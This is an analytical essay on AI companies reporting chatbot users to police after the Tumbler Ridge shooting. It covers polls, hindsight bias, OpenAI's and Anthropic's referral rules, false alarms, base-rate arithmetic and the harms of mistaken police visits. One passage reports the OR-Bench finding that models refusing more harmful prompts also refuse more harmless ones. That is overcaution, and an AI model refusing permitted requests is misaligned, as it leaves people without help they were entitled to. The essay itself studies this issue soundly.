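The clearest poll on a reporting duty comes from Canada. The Angus Reid Institute, a non-profit polling organisation, surveyed 4,005 adults online between 11 and 17 March 2026, about a month after the shooting. It asked whether, when people use a chatbot to discuss "illegal, or potentially illegal, topics", companies like OpenAI should "be legally required to report this to Canadian authorities". Of those surveyed, 32% said yes even if the activity was only potentially illegal, and another 45% said yes if it was illegal. The rest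 were opposed or unsure, and men were more likely than women to be opposed.

Angus Reid Institute's *Banning children under 16 from social media platforms widely supported by parents* (2026) combines the two groups to find that three-quarters of Canadians want companies to report users who break the law. This is accurate, but a law requiring such reports might not have covered the Tumbler Ridge attacker, whose June 2025 messages were probably not a crime. Only the 32% clearly supported a duty broad enough to cover those messages.

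The wording may also have confused respondents. Discussing illegal activity is usually legal, and those who answered "if it's illegal" may have been thinking of the planned attack rather than the conversation. The question did not mention violence, imminence or how sure a company should be, all of which lawmakers would have to address.

The Logic asked its subscribers a more specific question, whether chatbot companies should be required to report suspected violence. In April 2026, 77% of respondents supported the requirement, 10% opposed it and 13% were unsure (El Shennawy, 2026, *The vast majority of you think AI chatbot firms should report suspected violence*). The article's text describes the threat as "imminent", but the question printed with the results does not. The respondents were readers of a business publication who chose to take part, so the result cannot be generalized to all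 Canadians, and its similarity to Angus Reid's total is probably a coincidence.

The Logic's survey also asked the same people about privacy. Fewer than 1% "greatly" trusted technology and social media companies to safeguard their personal information. Most respondents wanted companies to report dangerous users to the police even though they did not fully trust those companies with their personal information.

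These views are compatible, since someone who distrusts OpenAI may prefer a legal duty because it leaves the company less room to protect itself. But the company's staff would still have to read private conversations and decide which ones to report. One reader was uneasy about what companies would treat as a suspected imminent threat, and another doubted that the government could handle the number of reports.

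Neither survey asked whether companies should search everyone's chats for signs of danger, and support for reporting does not imply support for such searches. People may picture an employee who comes across a threat and reports it, when in practice the employee sees it only because software has already scanned millions of harmless conversations. A fairer question would mention the scanning and the likelihood of false alarms, and might draw less support.

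Angus Reid also asked Americans its questions about social media, and 72% supported a ban for children under 16, compared with 75% of Canadians. The institute's release gives results on reporting chatbot users only for Canada, and the similar views on social media are weak evidence that Americans would agree with Canadians about the police reading chats.

Before the shooting, in August 2025, 85% of 1,518 Canadians polled by Leger said governments should regulate AI tools to ensure ethical and safe use, according to CTV News. In the spring of 2026, Leger found that 69% supported age restrictions on chatbots. Andrew Enns, a Leger executive, suggested that Tumbler Ridge and American court verdicts against Meta and Google might be among the reasons for people's concern, but the poll did not ask for their reasons, according to Narcity's *Most want social media, chatbot ban for kids*. No known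 poll asked Canadians the same reporting question before February 2026, so it is impossible to say how many people changed their minds because of the shooting.

### Hindsight bias

Angus Reid asked its question when respondents could already know how the Tumbler Ridge case had ended. Their answers may therefore reflect hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how predictable an outcome was once it is known.

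Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated the effect in 1975. He gave participants a description of an obscure nineteenth-century war and asked how likely each of several outcomes had been. Participants who were told that one of the outcomes had occurred rated it as more likely than participants who were not told an outcome. They did so even when he asked them to answer as if they did not know what had happened.

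The bias also affects judgements of blame. In an experiment published in 1995, Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski asked one group of people to decide, before any flood, whether a city should pay for precautions against one. About three-quarters thought a flood too unlikely to justify the expense. The researchers told another group that the flood had happened, and a majority of that group judged the city negligent for not having taken the same precautions.

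Like the city, OpenAI's managers could not know in June 2025 what the user would do. Everyone who has judged them since February 2026 has known what the user did, and the messages now read as the first stage of a plan. Geist, a Canadian law professor, calls the wish to hold someone responsible understandable, but warns that making AI companies liable for reporting private conversations would create its own risks.

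Hindsight cannot explain all of the criticism, however, because some OpenAI employees reportedly wanted to call the police before the shooting. Their concern is the best evidence that a reasonable person could have seen the danger at the time. This evidence is slightly weaker because the Wall Street Journal's sources described the debate after the shooting, when they may have remembered their doubts as stronger than they were. Messages written during the debate would not have this problem.

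The Florida suspect's questions are open to the same distortion. They seem to lead straight to the attack when read together afterward, but nobody reading the whole account beforehand would have known which ones to pick out.

OpenAI's leaders also kept quiet about the Texas teenager, but no attack followed, and so far they appear to have been right, or lucky. To judge whether the Tumbler Ridge decision was careless, an investigator would need to see the other accounts that alarmed OpenAI's reviewers around the same time and find out what became of the people behind them.

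## How AI companies changed their rules for calling the police

OpenAI loosened its referral rules between June 2025, when it banned the Tumbler Ridge attacker's first account, and February 2026, when it told the Canadian government about the change. O'Leary's letter of 26 February dates the change only to "several months ago", and the company did not answer repeated questions about the timing, according to Global News' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today*.

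The newer rules come from that letter and from the community safety post that OpenAI published on 28 April 2026.

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | "Credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others" | "Imminent and credible risk of harm to others", even if the user mentions no target, means or timing |
| If a case meets it | Reviewers "may" refer it | OpenAI notifies the police |
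| Who decides | Managers, after a debate among staff | Trained staff assess the case; OpenAI does not say who has the last word |
| Expertise | In-house threat specialists, according to the plaintiffs | Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases |
| Contact with Canadian police | No dedicated channel | Direct points of contact |
| Banned users who return | A detection system, which missed the attacker's second account | The same system, with promised improvements |

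### What the new wording changes

The main change is that reviewers can now refer someone to the police who has not described a concrete plan. OpenAI has not said what reviewers should look for instead. The risk must still be imminent, which is hard to judge when a user gives no date. Reviewers then have to rely on indirect signs, which might include the user writing about violence more often or becoming more agitated.

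The April post also leaves out the words "serious physical" and refers only to "harm to others". Read literally, that phrase could cover a punch or a campaign of harassment. But the post is a summary for the public, so the omission may mean nothing.

OpenAI's change from saying that it "may" notify the police to saying that it does is probably more important. The 2025 wording, which Gizmodo paraphrased as saying that reviewers "can" report an imminent threat, allowed OpenAI to stay silent about a case that met its own threshold. Staying silent would now contradict its public policy, although OpenAI could easily rewrite the blog post that states it.

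Neither document says who makes the final decision, which is the most disputed part of what happened in June 2025. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports allegations that OpenAI's global affairs team, led by the political strategist Chris Lehane, blocked recommendations to alert the police. OpenAI denies this. If the claim is true, people responsible for the company's relations with governments and the public overruled people whose job was to judge threats. The April post describes trained reviewers, structured criteria and expert advice, but a company could have all of these and still give its global affairs team a veto.

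According to O'Leary's letter, outside specialists in mental health, behaviour and law enforcement helped OpenAI refine its criteria, and the mental health and behavioural experts also help assess difficult cases. They are presumably better than general reviewers at telling a user in crisis from a dangerous one. OpenAI has not said how many experts there are, how quickly they respond or whether it can overrule them.

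The ministers suggested the direct points of contact. OpenAI had no Canadian office at the time of the letter. By late April, it said it had set up a direct channel to the police, according to DW. Such a channel saves time because a tip about a user abroad may otherwise have to pass through several agencies. In a Brazilian case in 2026, for example, OpenAI alerted the FBI, which alerted Brazil's Ministry of Justice.

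O'Leary promised that OpenAI would get better at detecting banned users who return, with priority for the most dangerous offenders, but did not explain how. Some secrecy is reasonable, since an explanation would help people evade detection. She also promised that OpenAI would periodically reassess the thresholds at which its software flags possible violence. This could matter as much as the new referral criteria, because reviewers can apply those criteria only to conversations that reach them.

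In October 2026 OpenAI announced measures short of referring users to the police. ChatGPT will be able to end a chat when a user seems fixated on violence, and OpenAI may temporarily pause an account after several such chats, according to Reuters' *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026). ChatGPT will also give all users less detail about past mass attacks and their perpetrators, whatever their reason for asking. Constantin (2026) reports in *ChatGPT teen safety* that ChatGPT will not reconstruct an attack or compare in detail how much harm different attacks caused. These limits respond to the concern that attackers may be drawn to the publicity that killings bring, which calling the police does not solve. Both the Florida suspect and the Tumbler Ridge attacker had discussed such publicity.

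Since July, OpenAI has alerted parents with linked accounts when it deactivates their teenager's account over violence. A parent can act on a suspicion that would be too weak for the police, and the teenager does not get a police file. But the alert reaches only families that have linked their accounts, and some parents will learn little from it. Police had already been to the Tumbler Ridge attacker's home several times, so another warning to the household might not have changed much.

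### Whether OpenAI would now report the Tumbler Ridge attacker

O'Leary claims that OpenAI would now report the account it banned in June 2025 to the police. This is plausible, since some employees reportedly wanted to call the police even under the stricter rule then in force.

However, OpenAI had little choice but to say this. Telling ministers 16 days after the shooting that its improved rules would still have missed the killer would have given them a reason to legislate. Whoever applied the new criteria to her messages also knew about the shooting, so hindsight bias may have made the messages look more alarming.

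OpenAI could test the claim by giving her June messages to reviewers unfamiliar with the case, mixed with messages from other users its software flagged in the same weeks. The claim would be convincing if the reviewers referred her and only a few others. If they referred hundreds of others too, it would still be true, but the police would have received her name among many and might not have given it much attention.

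The claim also depends on OpenAI finding the account. If the company changed its criteria several months before February 2026, as O'Leary's letter suggests, the new rules were in force for part of the time the attacker used her second account. They made no difference because, as far as anyone knows, no reviewer saw that account.

### Altman's apology and OpenAI's promises

Most of OpenAI's specific promises came before Altman's apology. In *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*, Osman (2026) reports that Solomon told Altman in early March he wanted the company to review every message it had flagged in the past year and reconsider whether to refer it to the RCMP. In a statement quoted by CKOM, Solomon said Altman had agreed to apply the new standards retroactively and promptly report any missed cases.

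Altman also confirmed that OpenAI would set up a direct contact for the RCMP and refer users in distress to local services. O'Leary had already offered both, and BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting* noted that Altman's commitments closely mirrored her letter. The review of old cases was the important addition, because it could have found people who were still dangerous but would have been missed by a new threshold applied only to future flags.

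Other commitments were vaguer. OpenAI agreed only to assess how it might include Canadian experts in privacy, mental health and law enforcement when it reviews high-risk cases involving Canadian users. Particle News, a news aggregator, reports that OpenAI also agreed to let the Canadian AI Safety Institute review its safety and referral protocols, and to work with British Columbia on recommendations for a federal reporting threshold. An outside review would be valuable because the public has seen only summaries of the protocols.

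Eby said that Altman had agreed to apologize publicly and coordinate the apology with the mayor of Tumbler Ridge. Altman's letter of apology, dated 23 April according to Reuters' *OpenAI chief apologizes for not reporting shooting suspect to police* (2026), came more than ten weeks after the shooting. He wrote that an apology was necessary "to recognize the harm" and the loss the community had suffered, as quoted in Global News' *OpenAI CEO apologizes to Tumbler Ridge for not alerting police* (2026). He also committed the company to finding ways to prevent similar tragedies.

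Altman apologized for OpenAI's failure to alert the police to the account it had banned in June. His apology did not cover what ChatGPT told the attacker, which the public had not yet read about. It also does not contradict OpenAI's later argument in court that it had no legal duty to warn anyone, because a company can regret a legal decision.

OpenAI published its community safety post five days after the date on Altman's letter. Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late* criticized the company for not mentioning Tumbler Ridge or any other specific act of violence linked to ChatGPT. OpenAI may have been cautious because of the lawsuits it faced, but the omission makes the post less useful, since readers cannot tell which rules existed before the shooting and which OpenAI added in response to it.

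British Columbia's lawsuit alleges that OpenAI never delivered the reforms it promised, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026). This general charge seems too strong, because OpenAI says it has set up the police channel and has since announced new safeguards. The review of old cases is much harder to check from outside. If OpenAI has told the RCMP about dozens of people it had missed, the old threshold would seem to have been badly wrong, but OpenAI's transparency page contains no figures on the review.

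### Referrals and arrests

OpenAI reported more than 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026, or about two a day. It had reported more than 900 million weekly ChatGPT users at the end of March, so the quarter's total is roughly one referral for every 4.5 million users. Rijo points out that the company did not say which countries or agencies received the referrals, how many concerned threats against particular people, or how many led to arrests or charges. OpenAI also did not publish a total for any earlier quarter, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the looser criteria have produced more referrals.

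OpenAI said the referrals were "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots" and linked to two news reports as evidence. One is about a 36-year-old farmer in the Brazilian state of Espírito Santo. The authorities accused him of using ChatGPT over two months to discuss plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. Police arrested him after OpenAI's tip reached Brazil through the FBI. He was released on 13 August after 54 days in custody, with an electronic bracelet and an order not to approach his son.

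OpenAI must have made this referral before the third quarter, because if the farmer spent 54 days in custody, police arrested him around 20 June. His case is therefore not one of the 200, though it is evidence that a referral can lead to an arrest.

It is also uncertain whether the arrest prevented a killing. The farmer's lawyer says the farmer is not guilty and that OpenAI gave investigators only what he had typed, without ChatGPT's replies. If the replies were left out, the police could not see whether the chatbot had encouraged him, introduced the violent ideas or treated the conversation as fiction. Even so, a child may have been in danger, and a temporary order keeping his father away does much less harm than ignoring a real plan.

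The second report describes a cyberstalking case in South Palm Beach, Florida. Cyberstalking can be frightening and can come before violence, but it is not itself a violent plot. OpenAI presumably chose the two cases because they were already public, so they may not be typical. It may have stronger cases that it cannot discuss while investigations continue.

OpenAI publishes more precise figures on government requests. Authorities made 28 emergency requests for user data in the first half of 2026, according to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*. In the second half of 2025 they made 10, and OpenAI disclosed data in response to only one. The increase may mean that police have learned to ask about chatbots, although the numbers are too small to support a firm conclusion. The authorities initiated these requests, so they don't count as referrals.

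The same page lists 126,597 reports that OpenAI made to the American clearinghouse for child sexual abuse material in the first half of 2026. US law requires those reports. Reports about violence are voluntary, and for these OpenAI has published only a rounded total for a single quarter. Since the company can evidently count its reports, it has probably chosen not to publish fuller figures on violence.

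OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months. The first, due in early 2027, will cover July to December 2026. It is supposed to include anonymized examples, policy changes and "relevant data", but Rijo found no commitment to publish referrals by country, account bans or the number of chats that ChatGPT ends. A count of referrals would not show whether the system works unless OpenAI also learned from the police how many of the people it reported had turned out to be dangerous.

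### The rules of other companies

Other companies' rules differ from OpenAI's, so whether the police hear about a user could depend on which company's chatbot the person used. Anthropic's written rules are broader than OpenAI's because they also cover serious harm to property. Anthropic reported a threat against a Florida sheriff's office, but the threat was so explicit that it would probably have met OpenAI's threshold too, so the case does not show that Anthropic reports more readily in practice.

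Cheon and colleagues found that Google's and xAI's documents do not name the police as a recipient, but a clause that allows disclosure to protect people could still cover a call to the police. Such a clause would make it harder for users to work out what might happen to their chats. The lawsuit over Google's 38 alleged flags suggests that its software also scans conversations, but that case concerned a suicide, so it is weak evidence of how Google handles threats to others.

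Meta's figure of more than 800 contacts with police in 2025 is about 200 a quarter, about the same as OpenAI's recent total. But the two are hard to compare, because Meta counted only possible school attacks, and its total probably includes posts on Facebook and Instagram, which other users can see and report. OpenAI's total covers all kinds of violence and comes mostly from conversations that nobody else could see.

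These differences make it difficult to say which company is most cautious. A company with a low threshold may still report fewer people than one with a high threshold if it searches less thoroughly or its software misses most threats. Comparing them properly would require figures for flags, human reviews and referrals that each company counted in the same way.

### Should companies set their own thresholds?

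Companies can change their rules much faster than a parliament can pass a law. OpenAI sent its letter two days after meeting Canadian ministers, whereas Canada had been discussing online safety legislation since at least 2021 without passing it. If O'Leary's dates are right, OpenAI had begun to loosen its criteria before the shooting made them controversial.

But OpenAI was also under pressure, because Solomon had said he would give the company a chance to respond before turning to legislation. Its quick response is therefore weak evidence that companies would act as fast without the prospect of a law. *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* (Owen and Hayes, 2026), a memo to ministers dated the day of the Ottawa meeting, argued for immediate legislation covering chatbots.

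Flexibility is a better argument for voluntary rules. Dangerous people do not all write alike, and a company can revise its criteria when it learns of a new pattern. It can also try milder measures that a law focused on the police might leave out, such as alerting a parent or pausing an account. Laidlaw, the Calgary law professor, told The Canadian Press, in an article carried by 620 CKRM, that she did not want people to see a reporting requirement as an easy step the government had overlooked, because it is "really hard to write this appropriately".

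The same flexibility lets a company raise its threshold again once public attention has moved on. OpenAI has refused to say when it last changed its rules, so outsiders might learn little about such a change. In February, Eby called the new commitments "cold comfort" and said companies could not be trusted to set their own thresholds, especially when they faced no apparent consequences for missing them. The lawsuits may still lead to consequences, but only after people have died and only if the plaintiffs win or OpenAI settles.

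OpenAI has a reason to keep secret the exact signs that lead to a referral, because some users would learn to avoid them. Publishing totals, error rates or the date of a policy change would not help anyone hide a plan. Secrecy also makes it harder to write a good law. Fraser, the justice minister, said in February that the government needed to understand which conversations the police were "currently blind to", and only the companies can tell him.

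The conflict of interest is more serious. A company that reports a user may also be giving the police evidence against its own product, so it has an incentive not to report, whether or not the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs are right that this influenced the decision in June 2025. If the Brazilian lawyer is right that OpenAI handed over only the user's side of the conversation, a company can also report a user without revealing what its chatbot said.

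Since Tumbler Ridge, however, companies have also had a strong reason to report too much. A missed attacker can bring lawsuits, ministers' anger and months of bad publicity, while a false alarm mostly harms the user, who may never find out why the police came. A self-interested company might therefore report many people it does not consider dangerous. Whether it reported too much or too little, it would be judging a user's danger partly by how a mistake would affect the company.

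Having the police or an independent body review a sample of cases, including some that the company decided not to refer, would help with both problems. It would also reduce users' privacy, because more people would read conversations that had led to no action. Removing names would only partly protect users, since long chats often contain details that identify the writer.

Uneven standards are the easiest problem for a law to fix. Under the common minimum that Eby wanted, what the police learned would depend less on which chatbot a person used, and companies could still report less obvious dangers. The minimum would not make their software equally good at finding threats. If Laidlaw is right that the minimum would resemble OpenAI's 2025 policy, it would require more of companies with weaker rules but might still have left the Tumbler Ridge decision to OpenAI's managers.

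## False alarms and the difficulty of predicting rare attacks

On a Friday afternoon in August 2026, a man told Claude that he had bought a semi-automatic rifle and had Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "in his sights". Anthropic banned his account and contacted the San Francisco police the following Tuesday morning, according to *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026). The man told The San Francisco Standard, a local news site, that he had been joking. Police did not charge or detain him, according to *The chatbot murder guide* (Dominican Republic Post, 2026), a reprint of an Al Jazeera article.

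A false positive is someone a company flags or refers who would not have attacked anyone. The man may well be one, but the lack of charges doesn't prove it, because prosecutors need evidence of a crime and a dangerous person may not have left any. His claim that the threat was a joke doesn't prove it either, since someone who was serious would probably say the same.

Even if he was harmless, Anthropic may have been right to refer him. He had named a target and claimed to own a weapon, and the company could not see his face or hear his tone. Its fear was plausible. Days later, security guards in its lobby stopped a man who said an executive would be killed. Hindsight bias can make a reasonable referral look foolish when no attack follows.

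The way Anthropic made the referral is easier to criticize. It waited almost four days, which is far too long if it believed an attack was imminent. The employee who spoke to the police said he was not worried for his own safety but wanted the incident documented, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Anthropic Reported Users to SFPD for Threats Made in Claude Chats* (2026), which draws on police records the Standard reviewed.

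Anthropic told officers that the man "was going to kill everyone at Anthropic", but it did not give them the chats, according to Common Dreams' *Anthropic Building a 'Pre-Crime' System to Surveil Anti-AI Dissenters, Investigation Shows*. The reporter Boguslaw says in The American Prospect that the company cited internal policy. The police therefore had to rely on a summary from Anthropic, the alleged target, to judge whether the man was joking.

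### Other disputed referrals

Anthropic reported threats against its staff to the San Francisco police at least nine times in 2026. Five of these threats came from conversations with Claude or the company's customer support service. In all five cases Anthropic gave the police identifying information about the user, even when its own security staff doubted the threat.

In July, a user told Claude that they would bomb Anthropic's headquarters that afternoon. Anthropic reported the threat to the police the next day, too late to prevent a bombing. Its analyst told them that he did not find the threat credible because no attack had occurred. By that reasoning, any threat would stop being credible once its deadline passed without an attack.

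A man in Oklahoma, angry about a refund, wrote in a support chat in June that he would come to the office with his pistol. Anthropic has no office in Oklahoma, but a security employee at the company considered the threat credible because a background check had found a history of violence. The man later told the Standard that Anthropic "did what it was supposed to do". He also said he still uses Claude, so the company apparently did not consider him dangerous enough to ban, despite the referral.

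The clearest false alarm comes from South Korea. On 24 November, a man in his 40s in Namyangju, near Seoul, grew annoyed with Claude's answers and threatened to blow up Anthropic's headquarters. Anthropic told the FBI, which told the Korean police. Officers went to his home on 2 December to look for explosives, and local media reported that a tactical unit joined them. The police found nothing and closed the case, according to New Vision's *Police raid South Korean man's home over threat to Claude AI chatbot* (2026). The man told them he had sworn at the chatbot in anger, as a joke, according to a Korean news article, *앤트로픽 AI 쓰다가⋯남양주 살던 40대, 美 FBI에 정보 넘어간 사연은?* (김, 2026).

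In all but one of these cases, Anthropic was reporting threats against itself, so they are weak evidence of how it treats threats to strangers. The exception is the woman in Florida who allegedly threatened a sheriff's office. Brinsa reports that she told investigators she used Claude as a diary. But she had also written that she had a new gun, and she now faces a second-degree felony charge, according to *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026).

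Another Florida case shows what can make a referral convincing. In the spring of 2026, a 25-year-old financial analyst told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month, and OpenAI informed the FBI. An officer who read his messages saw rehearsal and planning rather than vague venting, according to ifeng's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), a Chinese summary of a USA Today report. The woman had also saved many harassing and threatening messages he had sent her.

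In August he pleaded guilty to three felonies, including aggravated stalking and making written death threats. The court withheld a formal finding of guilt and put him on probation for eight years. Nobody can say whether he would have killed her. He had told ChatGPT he had bought several guns, but his lawyer said he owned none, according to 박 (2026), in *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포*. The referral was justified even if he would never have killed her, because he was already committing a crime against her.

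### One billion users and 100 attackers

Mistaken referrals would be common even if companies were very good at spotting danger, because such a small share of users will commit an attack.

Suppose that an AI company has one billion users, of whom 100 will carry out an attack in the next year. Its software flags 99% of these future attackers and wrongly flags only 0.1% of everyone else. The number of flags is then:

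- True flags: 100 × 0.99 = 99
- False flags: 999,999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000,000

Only about one flagged user in 10,000 is a future attacker. The software correctly clears 99.9% of harmless users, but there are so many of them that the 0.1% it wrongly flags far outnumber the attackers.

Suppose that human reviewers read every flagged conversation and refer 90% of the true cases and 0.1% of the false ones to the police. The police receive about 89 true referrals and 1,000 false ones, so roughly one in 12 concerns a real attacker. The software misses one attacker and reviewers dismiss the flags on ten others, so the police receive no referral for 11 attackers.

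The company can change this result by moving its referral threshold. The middle row of the table is the example above, and the other two rows show stricter and looser reviewers, all with invented figures.

| Referral threshold | True flags referred | False flags referred | Attackers referred | Harmless people referred | Share who are attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 50% | 0.01% | 50 | 100 | 1 in 3 |
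| Middle | 90% | 0.1% | 89 | 1,000 | 1 in 12 |
| Low | 98% | 1% | 97 | 10,000 | 1 in 104 |

Lowering the threshold from high to middle flags about 40 more attackers and 900 more harmless people, or 23 false alarms for each extra attacker. Lowering it again flags only eight more attackers and 9,000 more harmless people, or more than 1,100 false alarms for each extra attacker. The exact numbers depend on the assumptions, but when reviewers start with the most obvious cases, finding each further attacker generally brings more false alarms than the last.

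Referrals can be worthwhile even when most are mistaken, because a killing does so much more harm than an unnecessary police visit. If the police stopped one in ten of the attackers referred to them, the middle threshold would prevent about nine attacks a year, with roughly 110 mistaken referrals for each one prevented. Many people would accept that if a mistaken referral meant a short conversation at the door, but fewer would if it meant an armed raid. The low threshold would add 9,000 mistaken referrals and prevent less than one more attack a year, which is hard to defend even if each mistake meant only a short conversation.

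A company therefore can't choose a sensible threshold without knowing what the police will do with its referrals.

The example assumes that the software and the reviewers are more accurate than they are likely to be. ChatGPT receives 2.5 billion queries a day, so to produce only a million false flags a year, the software could wrongly flag only about one query in a million. Reviewers may also misjudge the harmless conversations that the software flags, because these are likely to be the most alarming ones. Reviewing a million flags a year at five minutes each would keep about 45 people busy full time.

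In another respect the example is too pessimistic, because it covers only mass attacks, which are much rarer than other serious violence. If 10,000 of the billion users were going to attack someone, the same software and reviewers would produce 8,910 true referrals and still only 1,000 false ones. A company that also looks for stalkers and violent former partners will be right far more often than one that looks only for mass shooters. One of the two cases OpenAI cited in support of its referrals concerned cyberstalking, so the rarity of mass shootings does not show that most of its referrals are mistaken.

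### Telling fiction and venting from intent

OpenAI acknowledged in April 2026 that people write to ChatGPT about violence in fictional, historical, political and personal ways. The company trains the model to recognize the difference. Fazl Barez, an AI safety researcher at the University of Oxford, told Al Jazeera that current models cannot "reliably" determine whether a conversation is purely hypothetical or likely to lead to harm. He said a company that sets its threshold too low could wrongly flag a novelist working out a murder plot.

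This is an expert's opinion rather than a measurement, but OpenAI said in October that it was still working on "how to recognize warning signs reliably", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). OpenAI did not define those signs.

Some of the best error rates for chat filters come from the narrower task of recognizing requests for help with weapons of mass destruction. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) reported in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that Anthropic's improved filters refused only 0.05% of ordinary traffic, a rate low enough that a user would rarely notice. Applied to 2.5 billion queries a day, the same rate would produce 1.25 million flags, about 500 times as many as the worked example allows. A filter for violent intent would also face a harder task than recognizing a subject, because it would have to judge whether the writer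 means what they say.

Models have had trouble even with the simpler task of telling dangerous requests from ones that only sound dangerous. Cui and colleagues (2025) tested 32 models in *OR-Bench* and found that models that rejected more harmful prompts also tended to reject more harmless ones, with a rank correlation of almost 0.9. Much of their apparent safety seems to have come from general caution rather than better judgement. Newer models may do better, but a monitoring system with the same weakness would catch more attackers mainly by flagging more users overall, including harmless ones.

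Predicting what someone will do is harder still. Spittal and colleagues (2025) reviewed 53 studies of machine-learning systems that used health records to predict suicide and self-harm. Of the people these systems classed as high risk, only 6% later died by suicide. Among people who later died by suicide or sought treatment for self-harm, the systems had classed more than half as low risk. Suicide is far more common than mass murder, and health records contain diagnoses and past attempts that an AI company usually lacks. However, a chat can reveal what someone is thinking now, which an older health record cannot.

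To measure the error rate in detecting violent intent in chats, researchers would have to learn what flagged users went on to do. AI companies have the conversations, while the police know about most of the arrests and attacks, so neither can easily do the study alone.

Reviewers who ignored anything that could pass for fiction would avoid flagging many novelists, but they would also have ignored the Tumbler Ridge attacker's scenes of gun violence.

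Blunt threats are easier for software to find, but they may not come from the most dangerous people. Robert Fein and Bryan Vossekuil reported in 1999 that, of 83 people who had attacked or come close to attacking prominent public figures in the United States, fewer than a tenth had communicated a direct threat to the target or to the police. A threat against Anthropic's chief executive, typed into Anthropic's own chatbot, closely resembles a direct threat to the target. Ignoring such messages would be reckless, but the users who send them may be quite different from those planning an attack.

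### What a mistaken referral costs

The South Korean visit ended without injury, but police visits can be fatal. In 2020, an officer in Edmundston, New Brunswick, shot and killed a 26-year-old woman during a wellness check. In 2017, police in Wichita, Kansas, killed an unarmed man at his door after a hoax caller reported a shooting and a hostage situation at his address. Such hoaxes, known as swatting, could also begin with a chatbot. After OpenAI described its referral policy in 2025, Futurism asked how the company would stop people from making violent threats while impersonating someone else, and how it could locate users precisely enough to send help. A wrong address would send officers to someone who had not written the messages.

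People in a mental health crisis are especially likely to be flagged and to be harmed by the response. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users, more than a million people, had conversations containing explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Many attackers are suicidal beforehand, so a reviewer might reasonably treat such messages as a warning sign. But almost everyone who writes them is a danger only to themselves, if to anyone, and sending armed officers to their homes could make the crisis much worse.

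Monitoring may also discourage people from confiding in a chatbot. Huxiu's *第一个被AI 报警抓进去的人* (2026), a Chinese commentary on the case of the financial analyst, argues that users who fear surveillance will censor themselves, which could hide people who need help. The article offers no data, but the concern is plausible because, as Osman's *The push to regulate chatbots after Tumbler Ridge is raising privacy fears* (2026) points out, people often treat these conversations like a diary or a talk with a friend. In August 2025, 83% of Canadians were already worried about their privacy when using AI, according to a Leger poll cited there.

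Other parts of the internet provide better evidence of such a chilling effect. Jonathon Penney, a legal scholar, found in 2016 that traffic to Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects had dropped by roughly 20 to 30% after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American government surveillance. Reading an encyclopedia is legal, so the people who stopped were mostly giving up something harmless. The effect on chatbot users could be larger, because confiding in a chatbot is more personal and the fear of a police visit may be greater. It could also be smaller, because users may be unwilling to lose what they get from these conversations.

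Monitoring could also silence the wrong people. The Tumbler Ridge attacker allegedly kept confiding in ChatGPT even after a ban. If determined attackers keep talking while anxious but harmless users stop, monitoring remains nearly as useful for catching attackers, but the harmless users lose a place to talk. If would-be attackers stop too, the company loses the disclosures it hoped to detect, although the attackers may also lose a planning tool.

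Taylor Owen, who directs a media and technology centre at McGill University, told Osman that companies already monitor conversations without any regulation. The surveillance would therefore predate any new law, though many users might first learn of it through the law.

The other common objection, which Laidlaw raised with The Canadian Press, is that police may lack the capacity to handle the referrals. How serious this problem is depends mostly on how much human review flags get before they reach police. The FBI's public tip line received more than a million calls and online tips in 2017. Another 1,000 referrals a year, as in the middle row of the table, would add less than 0.1 percent to that total, but a million unreviewed flags could overwhelm the tip line.

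The number of tips also understates the work they create. The Korean threat alone occupied the FBI and police in another country, reportedly with a tactical unit in reserve.

Police can also overlook a credible tip among many others. In January 2018, a caller warned the FBI about a young man's guns, desire to kill and erratic behaviour. The FBI never passed the warning to its Miami office, and less than six weeks later he killed 17 people at a high school in Parkland, Florida. Each false referral makes such a failure a little more likely, and officers who have repeatedly investigated jokes may take the next report less seriously.

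Few of these harms fall on the companies, which adds to their incentive to report too much. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, told the Standard that this pressure increases with public hatred of the companies.

### Referral as the start of an inquiry

Threat assessment addresses much of this problem because its practitioners can respond to a report of alarming messages without having to predict who will attack. They can look into the person's situation and ask what might change it. A one-in-12 chance of an attack is more than enough to justify such questions, though far too low to justify an arrest.

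Schools have tried this approach with students who make threats. In a field test in Virginia that Dewey Cornell and colleagues published in 2004, school teams assessed 188 threats by talking to the students and to people who had heard them. The teams judged about 70% to be "transient", meaning jokes or flashes of anger that they could resolve quickly with an explanation or apology. They treated the rest as more serious and took steps to protect the people at risk. None of the threats was known to have been carried out. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show that the assessments prevented violence, but it suggests that schools can sort most jokes from real threats by talking to those involved, without punishing everyone.

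The case of the Florida analyst was similar. Officers checked on his former girlfriend, who described his behaviour and showed them messages she had saved. By the time they arrested him, they had her account and those messages as well as his chats. In Tumbler Ridge, a referral might likewise have been more useful for adding to the police file than for predicting an attack.

An inquiry of this kind needs evidence, but Anthropic withheld the chats in the San Francisco case, and the officer in Florida saw only the analyst's side of the conversation, as allegedly happened in the Brazilian case too. Giving the police more of the conversation would expose more of the user's private life, but if the company tells them only that someone is dangerous, they have to trust its judgement.

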